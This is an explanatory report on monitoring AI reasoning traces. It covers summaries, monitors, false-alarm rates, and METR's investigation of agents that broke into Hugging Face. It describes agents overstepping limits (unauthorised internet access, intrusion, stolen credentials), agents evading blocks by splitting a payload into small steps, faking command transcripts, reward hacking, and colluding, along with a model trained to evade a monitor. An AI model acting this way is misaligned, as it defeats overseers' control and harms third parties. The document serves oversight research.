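If training can remove evidence from a trace, further training might restore it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its output, as measured by mutual information. This stage needs no examples labelled as good or bad. It also uses no monitor, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it instead of behaving better.

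The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to get past a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict and made the traces more relevant to the final answer.

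The compressed model most closely resembles commercial models that write less, and the result suggests that some lost evidence can be recovered. It is less clear whether the method would work as well on a model like Astra, which can solve many problems without writing anything. Rewarding informative traces might lead such a model to write down more of its reasoning, but this would add the computation and reading time that developers were trying to avoid.

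The reward may also fail to make traces give the real reason for an answer, because a trace that ends "so I'll answer C" predicts the answer perfectly without it. In the Lyme disease example, the trace already fits the diagnosis, so a reward for predicting the output might do little to make the model mention the patient's influence.

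## How reasoning summaries are made and what they leave out

A trace can contain all the evidence a monitor needs and still be too long for a person to read. A summary is quicker to read, but whether it includes that evidence depends largely on the summarizer's instructions about what to keep.

### The summary a customer sees

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google returns a summary with the final answer instead of the raw trace, a second model has usually written that summary from the trace. The customer doesn't see the instructions the second model followed.

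A summary much shorter than its trace can still take a long time to read. A summary one-fifth the length of a 78,000-token trace would have 15,600 tokens and take about 49 minutes to read at 238 words a minute.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a provider's summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose a model gets three different results for the same calculation and settles on the last one, 12. The summary "The model calculated the total and got 12" would be true, but it would leave out the other two results, which are a good reason to doubt the 12. The paper did not measure how often summaries leave out such details, because its experiments cover raw traces and internal activity in open-weight models.

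Sometimes the summary is empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases with three prompt settings. The models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, which the customer paid for, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the setting.

AISI had the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber trajectories. AISI intends to use summaries to monitor models during its cyber evaluations, and warned that such gaps could undermine this monitoring if they persist in deployment. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad cases when it has a summary and none when it doesn't. If 80% of summaries are missing at random, it catches only 18% of them overall. A monitor that also sees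 the agent's actions would do better, but those actions may not show why the agent took them.

An empty summary is also hard to interpret, because Astra sometimes writes an empty or nearly empty trace. The token count can help. If the provider reports 3,000 reasoning tokens but sends no summary, the customer can't see the reasoning, and monitoring software should record it as unread, not harmless. If the provider reports almost no reasoning tokens, the model wrote almost nothing.

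### Summaries of summaries

A summarizer can shorten text much further by cutting it into blocks, summarizing each block, and then summarizing the summaries. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on whole books in 2021, partly so that people could judge the results without reading each book. In 2025, Anthropic described using it to monitor how people used Claude to operate computers. A model summarized individual interactions and then summarized those summaries, which can expose misuse that is visible only across many interactions.

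A trace of 78,000 tokens can be cut into 39 blocks of 2,000. If the summarizer reduces each block to 100 tokens, the summaries total 3,900 tokens, or about 2,925 words, which take about 12 minutes to read. A second layer could condense these summaries into a single page of 400 tokens, which takes a little over a minute.

| What the person reads | Tokens | Time at 238 words a minute | Readers for 10,000 traces a day |
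|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 78,000 | 4.1 hours | 6,830 |
| Summary a fifth as long | 15,600 | 49 minutes | 1,370 |
| One layer: 39 summaries of 100 tokens | 3,900 | 12 minutes | 340 |
| Two layers: one page | 400 | 1.3 minutes | 35 |

Each layer can also lose evidence. If a telling passage has a 0.9 probability of surviving each layer, it survives two layers 81% of the time and three layers 73%. Readers may then overlook some of the passages that survive. The online workers who checked short moral explanations reported 69% of contradictions. At that rate, readers of a two-layer summary would catch about 56% of the contradictions in the original traces, though a one-page summary might be easier to check than those explanations.

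A plan that the model returns to throughout a trace is much more likely to survive summarization than a single remark. If a trace contains three revealing passages and each has an independent 81% chance of surviving, at least one reaches the reader more than 99% of the time. But the losses probably aren't independent, because the same summarizer follows the same instructions for every block. If it omits one doubt as unimportant, it will probably omit similar doubts elsewhere.

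*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes two ways to summarize a trace while the model is still writing it. A separate summarizer condenses each window of about 4,000 tokens into a summary of at most 512. In "append" mode, it summarizes each window on its own and keeps all the summaries. In "roll" mode, it reads the previous summary together with the new window and replaces both with one new summary.

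A trace of 78,000 tokens has about 20 windows. Append mode leaves up to 10,000 tokens, or about half an hour of reading, and each passage goes through the summarizer only once. Roll mode leaves at most 512 tokens, which take less than two minutes to read, but a passage in the first window goes through about 20 rounds of summarizing. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping a passage, one from the first window has a 12% chance of reaching the final summary, compared with 90% for one from the last window. The 12% is probably too low, since a point stands out more once it is in a short summary. If the chance is 90% in the first round and 99% in each later round, the overall chance rises to 74%. Even then, a rolling summary is more likely to include what the model wrote last.

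Some layered systems keep the raw text so that readers can check the summaries against it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes one for agent runs that total millions of tokens. An agent explores the messages from each task and writes a report on why the attempts failed or succeeded, and the system combines these reports into one overview. It also keeps the original traces, in raw and lightly cleaned versions. The readers are other agents, which improve the software around the model, but a human reviewer could use the same layers.

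People also seem to understand a trace better when they have an overview as well as the text. In *ReTrace* (2025), participants described a model's strategy better with interactive diagrams than with only the raw trace (median scores of 1.5 and 1.0 on a three-point scale). *ReasoningLens* (2026) presents a similar tool for traces of tens of thousands of tokens. It displays the trace as a graph with several levels of detail and uses software agents to look for errors.

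### Notes that replace a model's own reasoning

Some models write summaries for their own use. A long trace takes up memory and slows the model down, because it refers back to the earlier text to generate each new token. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause after each block of reasoning, write a short note about it, and continue from their notes without the block.

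To create training examples, the researchers used software to split 228,000 existing traces into sentences. A language model scored each gap between sentences from 0, for the middle of a calculation, to 3, for a major change of direction. An algorithm then chose where to cut each trace into blocks, favoring high-scoring gaps and blocks of similar size. The language model condensed each block into a note and, in a separate call, graded the note out of ten. If a note scored below 8, the model tried again with comments on the previous attempt.

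The average block had about 1,150 tokens and the average note 194. Whole traces shrank by a factor of about six, from 10,900 tokens to 1,850. At that ratio, the notes for a 78,000-token trace would take about 42 minutes to read. Mathematics traces shrank the most, to a median of 16% of their original length, and science traces the least, to 23%.

Only 28% of the notes passed on the first attempt. The others often lacked a formula or an intermediate value that later steps needed. After feedback, 92% passed. At that rate, all nine notes in a nine-note trace would pass only 47% of the time, assuming each passes independently. A model from the GPT-5 series both wrote and graded the notes, so the grader may have overlooked the same things as the writer.

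The grading scheme also gives more weight to what the model needs than to what a safety reviewer needs. Three of the ten points are for copying formulas exactly, two for keeping numbers and two for naming methods. Recording checks, avoiding invented content and putting the result first earn one point each. A note can therefore pass with a score of 9 despite containing an invented claim, and can score 10 even if it leaves out the model's uncertainty about what the user would want.

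The notes also leave out some of what the model carries forward. The model computes its internal representation of a note while the full block is still available, and it keeps that representation after discarding the block. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed these representations from the notes alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam fell by 15 percentage points. A person who reads the notes therefore has less information than the model does. A 32-billion-parameter model lost only 2.6 points on the 2026 exam, but it kept the original representations, so the small loss doesn't show that the written notes are nearly complete.

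### Why a brief aside disappears

Suppose the invented trace about the average of an empty list is part of a 2,000-token block. The most important sentences for a safety reviewer are "I should probably tell the user. But the task is to make the tests pass." They are about 17 tokens long, less than 1% of the block. If a 100-token summary gave each part of the block space in proportion to its length, these sentences would get about one token. Quoting them in full would take about 17% of the summary.

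Common summarizing instructions make the problem worse. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) cut traces at words like "Wait" and "Hmm", then had a language model extract the main conclusion of each piece in one or two sentences. For the invented trace, a good summary would be "The function should return 7 for an empty list." *GenMem* (2026), a system that builds reusable records of agent runs, uses a template for recording the steps that most affected the final answer. That template would probably exclude the model's aside about telling the user, since the model would have written the same code without it.

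Such summaries can still serve their purpose well. When Sarwar and colleagues had models discard their scratch work and continue from the conclusions, this saved 85% of the context on average, while performance on mathematical tasks fell by 8.67%. But that result measures how well a model can finish the problem, which it can do without the omitted aside.

Cao and Xie's training method encourages the summarizer to drop asides. The reward depends on how closely the reasoning model's predictions of the next tokens, given the summary, match its predictions given the full text. A sentence that doesn't change those predictions adds nothing to the reward. The training teaches the summarizer to keep track of progress. In a test with 64 multiplication problems in a row, 90.0% of the trained summaries recorded which problems the model had finished, compared with 51.8% of the untrained ones. By the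 same logic, the summaries should keep a plan that the model has yet to carry out, because the plan affects what it writes next, but they should be worse at keeping a doubt that the model has abandoned. Cao and Xie tested arithmetic, competition mathematics and puzzles, so nobody has checked this prediction on traces that contain misconduct.

A summary is more useful if the summarizer must list any doubts and anything the model decided not to tell the user. It might then write, "The model suspected that the expected 7 was a typo, considered telling the user, and didn't." That takes about 20 tokens, so it fits easily into a 100-token summary. But whoever writes the instruction has to think of such categories in advance. *GenMem* partly does this by asking for realistic remaining risks even when a run succeeds. A broader instruction to report anything unusual would cover more kinds of problem,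 but the summarizer would have to decide what counts as unusual.

Instructions to the summarizer don't help much when the trace itself uses innocent wording, as when Astra's trace described a forbidden workaround as code modularization. An accurate summary would repeat that description and leave out some of the surrounding detail that might make a reader suspicious.

### Quotations that answer a reviewer's question

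A model can extract the passages that bear on a reviewer's question instead of summarizing the whole trace. It returns them word for word, each with a pointer to its place in the raw trace. The reviewer then reads the text around each passage.

For example, a reviewer might ask whether the model left out anything the user would want to know. The tool returns the two sentences about telling the user, with a pointer to token 61,200, in block 31 of 39. The reviewer can then read the model's actual words in the 500 tokens around that point in less than two minutes.

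*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) includes instructions for a monitor that works in a similar way. In the simpler version, the monitor only reports whether it detected misbehavior. In the evidence-based version, it must also name the category, rate the severity and quote evidence from the response or the reasoning. A person who receives an evidence-based report can start by checking the quotation.

Extraction has a big advantage over ordinary summarizing because software can confirm that a quotation appears in the trace. An exact text search takes a fraction of a second and catches any invented quotation. It doesn't catch misleading selections, such as quoting "Let's sabotage the test" without the next sentence, "No, that would be wrong."

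The results also depend on the question. If the reviewer asks whether the model ran the tests after changing the code, the tool is unlikely to return the remark about telling the user. And if the tool returns nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the trace contains nothing relevant or the tool missed it. A layered summary can help the reviewer decide what to ask, and extraction then supplies the exact words.

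### What people and software get wrong with summaries

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared people given summaries written by GPT-4o-mini with people given raw traces. The participants, 25 in each group, were high school graduates. Each saw eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to decide which answers to accept and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

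| What people saw with the problem | All judgments correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% |
| Answer and summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% |
| Answer and raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because half of the answers were wrong.)

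People judged answers correctly more often with raw traces than with summaries, but only because they accepted more of the right answers. They rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones. With roughly 200 judgments in each group, the overall gap of about four points could easily be due to chance. Arguments for and against the answer helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, which suggests that a summarizer should also look for reasons to doubt what the model did.

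A larger experiment also found little benefit from summaries. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary with the model's answer performed about as well as those who saw only the answer. In an earlier rating study, people found summaries much easier to follow than raw traces, so a summary can seem clear without improving people's judgment. Neither experiment tested whether people could spot misconduct, and both used problems far smaller than a long agent task.

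Summarizers can also introduce errors. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compares several ways of getting models to summarize ordinary documents. Methods that produced summaries closer to a reference summary tended to be less faithful to the facts in the source, with a correlation of −0.685. This correlation may not hold for reasoning traces, which are a different kind of text. But a developer who chooses a summarizer because its output looks like a good summary may get one that makes more factual mistakes.

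Small error rates add up over a long trace. If each of 39 block summaries has an independent 1% chance of containing an invented claim, about 32% of traces will contain at least one. Investigating an invented claim wastes a reviewer's time, and believing an invented reassurance, such as "the model told the user about the typo", may lead the reviewer to miss a real problem.

### Moving trust from one model to another

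A person who relies on a summary has to trust that it takes the whole trace into account and represents it accurately and fairly. The summarizer may miss the same problems as the reasoning model, especially if the two had similar training. Agent trajectories also contain web pages and files written by strangers, which could include instructions aimed at the summarizer. Even an accurate summary will mislead the reader if the trace itself is misleading.

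However, the summarizer has a narrower job than the reasoning model, and people can test it on text they already know. For example, they can plant passages in traces and count how many appear in the summaries. If 90 out of 100 appear, the true share of such passages that the summarizer keeps is probably between 83% and 94%. Checking 100 one-page summaries by hand would take about two hours, so a small team could repeat the test whenever the summarizer changes.

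The result applies only to passages like the planted ones. A summarizer that always keeps "Let's sabotage the tests" may still drop "I will just return 7 for an empty list and move on." Testers should therefore vary the wording and position of the planted passages and include brief asides that don't affect the answer. A planted sentence may also stand out from the surrounding text, making the summarizer more likely to keep it than a real one.

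Researchers could use OpenAI's published monitorability tests to measure how much evidence a summarizer removes, at least for the kinds of behavior in the tests, because the evidence in them comes from the model's own reasoning. They could give the same monitor first the raw traces and then their summaries, and compare its scores.

If every sentence in a summary links to the raw text, a reviewer can verify a surprising claim in a minute or two. But the links don't lead to passages the summarizer left out, and a link can lead to the wrong place. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight models as monitors on 237 physics solutions. On average, they flagged 62% of the solutions that contained an error but identified the first faulty step in only 26%. When the monitors also had the correct final answer, they flagged 84% and identified the first faulty step in 38%. They also pointed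 to a step after the first error more often, so a reviewer who follows a link should also read the steps before it.

A false alarm can be more convincing when it points to a specific step. The researchers gave seven of the monitors sound solutions with a wrong final answer, and told them the answer was known to be correct. The monitors then flagged many solutions that they had previously accepted. In 83% of these new false alarms, they identified a particular step in the middle of the reasoning as the error, although that step was correct. A summarizer biased toward finding problems could likewise give a reviewer an exact location for one that doesn't exist.

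Using a summarizer from a different developer might reduce shared blind spots, but the evidence is thin. In the physics tests, two monitors checked traces from their own model families as well as from others. When the monitors weren't given the correct answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error detection rate was 8 percentage points lower on its own traces than on the rest, while Claude Fable 5's was 7 points higher on traces from another Claude model. When they were given the answer, both differences reversed. None of these differences was statistically significant. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, so the results can't show whether a model would cover up deliberate misconduct by a closely related model.

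The choice of model mattered much more. Without the correct answer, models scored from 0.525 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash, barely above chance) to 0.844 (Claude Fable 5) on the average of recall and the share of sound solutions accepted. A company that hires an outside summarizer mainly for independence could lose more than it gains if the outside model is weaker. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* says developers may rely on weaker monitors to save money, which requires strong models to write traces that weaker ones can follow. Astra's compressed style could make its traces harder for weaker models to follow. Another developer's model may also lack the context to understand some of Astra's phrases. To use such a model, the company would have to send its raw traces to a competitor or run the model on its own computers.

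Spot checks, which compare a summary with the raw text, are a good way to find common faults such as missing self-corrections or invented claims. Comparing a 2,000-token block with its 100-token summary takes less than seven minutes at 238 words a minute, so one person could check about 54 blocks in six hours. Checking whole traces takes far longer. A company that reads 1% of its 10,000 daily traces in full, at 78,000 tokens each, needs about 68 people reading six hours a day.

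Random checks are also unlikely to find a rare but serious omission. Suppose that each day 10 of the 10,000 traces contain misconduct and the summarizer drops the evidence from one of them. A team that checks 1% of the traces at random would find such an omission about once every 100 days. Planted passages are better for estimating how often the summarizer drops rare evidence, but random checks can reveal kinds of omission that nobody thought to test for.

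Outsiders can't make these comparisons for closed models unless the developer gives them access. Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers should let qualified third parties read raw traces, because outsiders need them to reproduce the developers' monitorability scores. They accept that developers have reasons for caution, since competitors could train models on the traces and some traces contain dangerous information. Their proposals include having evaluators work inside the companies, where they could compare summaries with the raw traces without publishing either. An ordinary customer can compare a summary with the model's actions and the token count, but not with the raw trace.

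## How traces are selected for human review

Even a one-page summary takes a person more than a minute to read, so a small team can't check millions of traces by reading summaries. Companies instead have software read every trace and send a small share to people for review.

OpenAI published an early test of this idea in March 2025. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, read the traces of a stronger reasoning model working on coding tasks. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, which means earning the score for a task without doing it as intended, for example by making a test pass without fixing the code. It detected reward hacking far better when it read the traces than when it saw only actions and outputs. A company could therefore use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one, as long as the stronger model's traces show what it is doing.

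### How software chooses what people read

A year later, OpenAI was monitoring its own employees' coding agents in this way, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). When an agent finishes a session, the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole conversation, including the agent's traces, its commands and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with company rules. Within 30 minutes of the session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level. If the case looks serious enough, the system alerts a safety or security team, and a person investigates.

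In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from staff provoking the agents to test them. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming.

That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about 200 a month. If each alert took 85 minutes to read, as a 27,000-token trace does, the month's alerts would take about 280 hours. Two or three people reading six hours a day could read them all.

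The monitor's misses are much harder to identify. OpenAI told Tarre's readers that it can't yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on ordinary work. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so both could miss well-hidden misbehaviour. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI cautioned that the test is easier than real work in several respects.

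After software has screened the traces, people can investigate what caused a problem. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It obscured suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked bad, then switched to an approach that followed the rules. Staff found that OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. After they rewrote the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

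### Paging people who can stop the work

In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's trace monitors did not run on that test.

In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to agents on a message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks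 later. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because the people who received the alert underestimated it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the company's monitoring and its rules for responding to alerts. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and read the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

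Under the new rule, responders who can't finish reading should stop the agent, which suits slow readers. In 30 minutes, a person can read about 9,500 tokens at 238 words a minute, or 4,000 at 100, and either is a small part of a long trajectory. The rule works only if false alarms are rare at the highest severity, since otherwise staff would keep halting legitimate experiments. An agent also has time to do harm before anyone stops it. An alert and a decision may take an hour, and an agent writing at 45 tokens a second, as GPT-6 Astra does in one test, produces 162,000 tokens in that time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

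OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well it would handle a future incident, which may look different, because OpenAI used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour in its retrospective reviews.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it requires the monitoring for every internal use with tools. OpenAI also applies similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost" (*Safety overview*, 2026).

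Severity levels also let a company compare models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol did on matched tasks. But the graders judged misalignment from the traces, and OpenAI had found that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, so some of the drop could come from missing evidence.

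### False alarms when misconduct is rare

A monitor that sounds very accurate can still send reviewers mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's models produce 10 million traces in a month, 10 of which contain serious misconduct, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 9 of those 10 traces, along with about 10,000 that contain no serious misconduct.

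true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The monitor works well, reducing 10 million traces to 10,009 alerts and catching nine of the ten bad traces. But only one alert in about 1,100 is genuine, and reading them all in full, at 27,000 tokens each, would take about 14,200 hours.

A team of ten can read for 1,200 hours a month if each person reads six hours a day for 20 days. The table shows how low the false positive rate must be for the team to keep up when reading 238 words a minute.

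| What a person reads for each alert | Hours to read 10,009 alerts | Alerts ten people can read in a month | False positive rate they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage of 500 tokens | 263 | 45,700 | 0.46% |
| A trace of 27,000 tokens | 14,200 | 846 | 0.0084% |
| A trace of 78,000 tokens | 41,000 | 293 | 0.0028% |
| A trajectory of 1,000,000 tokens | 526,000 | 23 | 0.00014% |

For traces of 27,000 tokens, the team has time to check at most one false alarm per 12,000 harmless traces. For trajectories of a million tokens, it has time for one in about 700,000. If the monitor marks the right passage, however, the original false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low enough for ten people to check all the alerts in less than a week. The passage has to contain enough context for a person to judge it, and a single passage may not when a plan develops over many steps.

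Reviewers also make mistakes. If they were as accurate as the online workers who caught 69% of contradictions in short traces, they would recognize about six of the nine genuine cases and escalate about 1,550 harmless ones. Their job would also be harder than those workers' job, because they would see more than a thousand harmless cases for each genuine one.

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the severity threshold, but the monitor will then miss more bad traces. For example, if a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.008% and recall to 50%, the team gets about 800 false alerts, which it can read, but the monitor misses five of the ten bad traces.

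Running two monitors in sequence can reduce false alarms. Suppose each has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. The first flags about 100,000 harmless traces. The second reads only what the first flagged, and keeps about 1,000 of the harmless traces. Both monitors flag about nine of the ten bad traces, which is the same recall as in the original example with a tenth of the false alarms. Because the second monitor reads only about 1% of the traces, it can use more compute on each. In practice, the monitors' errors won't be fully independent. Both may miss a trace that describes a forbidden workaround as "code modularization", and both may flag a harmless discussion of sabotage in a novel.

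OpenAI reported at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories for its coding agents, so the false positive rate at that level was no higher than about 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example. A team of people can review that many alerts. The figures don't show how much recall OpenAI gave up to reach that rate.

### What a random sample can show

Alerts can't reveal what the monitor misses, so people also need to read some traces that it didn't flag. If a share p of traces is bad and a person reads n traces chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad trace is:

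1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one trace in 100 is bad, reading 50 traces chosen at random gives a 39% chance of finding at least one bad trace, and reading 300 gives a 95% chance. If a person reads 300 and finds no bad traces, the true share of bad traces is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of traces read.

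For a company with 10 million traces, an upper limit of 1% still allows for 100,000 bad ones. Reviewers have to read about 30,000 traces to have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in one trace in 10,000. At 27,000 tokens each, that takes 42,500 hours, or almost three years for the team of ten. If only ten of the 10 million traces are bad, reviewers have to read about 3 million to have the same chance of catching one.

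All of this assumes that readers recognize bad traces. If they notice only 69% of them, 300 clean readings put the limit at about 1.4% instead of 1%, and the sample of 30,000 grows to 43,000. If the traces contain no sign of the misconduct, reading more of them doesn't help.

Small random samples work well for common behaviour. If 30% of trajectories show some pattern, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include several examples, and a person can read them closely enough to understand it.

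A company can find more bad traces in the same reading time by sampling some traces more heavily than others. Suppose the monitor missed 100 bad traces among 10 million, and 50 of them are among the 100,000 that it rated most suspicious without flagging them. One trace in 2,000 in that group is bad, so a random sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A random sample of all 10 million would need 300,000 traces for the same chance. The company should still sample some of the other traces, because a monitor can give a very low score to a kind of misconduct it doesn't recognize.

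### What it costs to read everything, and where monitors fail

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Companies accept the expense because paying people to read the same text would cost far more. The 78,000 output tokens that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged per task in September cost $3.90. As a rough comparison, monitoring would cost 78 cents if it added a fifth to that, while a person paid $30 an hour would need 4.1 hours to read the text, at a cost of $123.

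At 78 cents per task, monitoring 10 million tasks costs $7.8 million, so companies have a reason to use cheaper monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* mainly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because stronger ones are expensive to run on every task. Depending on the model, the share of misbehaviour missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Some models rarely flagged harmless behaviour, but two older Llama models did so much more often. A monitor that misses 70% of misbehaviour would catch three of the ten bad traces in the earlier example.

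A monitor has to read a trace in pieces if the trace is longer than its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *AutoMonitor-Bench* required open models to have a window of at least 32,768 tokens. A model with exactly that window has to read a 78,000-token trace in three pieces and a million-token trajectory in 31. Each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it flags about 3% of harmless million-token trajectories. It can also miss misconduct spread across pieces, such as a background program that an agent installs early and uses much later.

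A larger context window doesn't guarantee that the monitor uses all of the text. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, the researchers built trajectories with no evidence either way, and monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, about what guessing would produce. When the researchers made the task solvable by giving monitors a pair of trajectories and a rule to apply, length affected the scores. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short trajectories did barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short trajectories did not predict this drop.

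The paper warns against averaging the seven monitors' results. Average performance declines smoothly with length, but no individual monitor follows that pattern, since some continue to perform well and others get sharply worse. A company therefore has to test its own monitor at the lengths it will encounter in use. Sixty-four turns is an ordinary length for an agent, since Fable 5.1 averaged 60 turns per task on a set of professional tasks.

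### How METR investigated 1,200 agents

The break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders a rare chance to work with raw traces on this scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

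METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning. OpenAI withheld the exact lengths, but many were several million tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million, reading them all once would take about 68,000 hours. That would take the three investigators more than ten years if each read six hours a day. At that pace, they could have read about two million tokens in the six days they had, or less than 0.2% of the total.

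GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. OpenAI eventually allowed the project to process up to 400 million tokens a minute, more than a million times the speed of one human reader. The project used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript.

Sol went through all the transcripts 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every stretch of text, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, went back to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote reports.

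The investigators read many of the messages on the board and parts of many transcripts. Sol chose most of those parts, while a few were chosen by OpenAI's researchers or at random. The investigators also had to read what Sol wrote, which came to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take 35 hours to read. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches, which covered large joint projects, how the agents organized their teams, and how they evaded security checks.

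#### What the software missed

Sol's mistakes were sometimes serious. While preparing a chart, it overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol's first search for deception missed cases where agents had faked the record of their commands. Some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test of the trick, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A person who saw those two lines would know that something was wrong. The investigators added a search specifically for tampering only after follow-up work turned up some examples. That search found 96 transcripts with faked commands, about 7% of the set, but it missed the faking by the agent that had started the message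 board. METR thinks this is mostly because the tampering was complex and ran in background processes that were hard for Sol to follow.

Sol's accounts also tended to favour the agent it was reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as harmless diagnostics. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved the behaviour.

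The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol was misleading them on purpose. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and reading about agents that worked together might have encouraged Sol to protect them. The investigators saw no case of lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

#### What METR could conclude

METR used random sampling to check how complete its evidence was. By the second visit, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had Sol look for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and Sol could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

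OpenAI then collected a much fuller set for a third visit, and METR repeated the test. This time, Sol traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. With one failure in 100, we can be 95% confident that agents missing from the set wrote less than about 5% of the messages, which fits METR's conclusion that agents in the set wrote well over 95%. A sample of 100 was enough because METR was estimating a large share, and tracing a message didn't require a person to read a whole transcript.

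The traces also gave direct evidence of why agents joined in. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A reader can see in a few seconds that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. It is less certain how common each motive was, because the investigators didn't have time to check Sol's labels carefully. Sol found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time.

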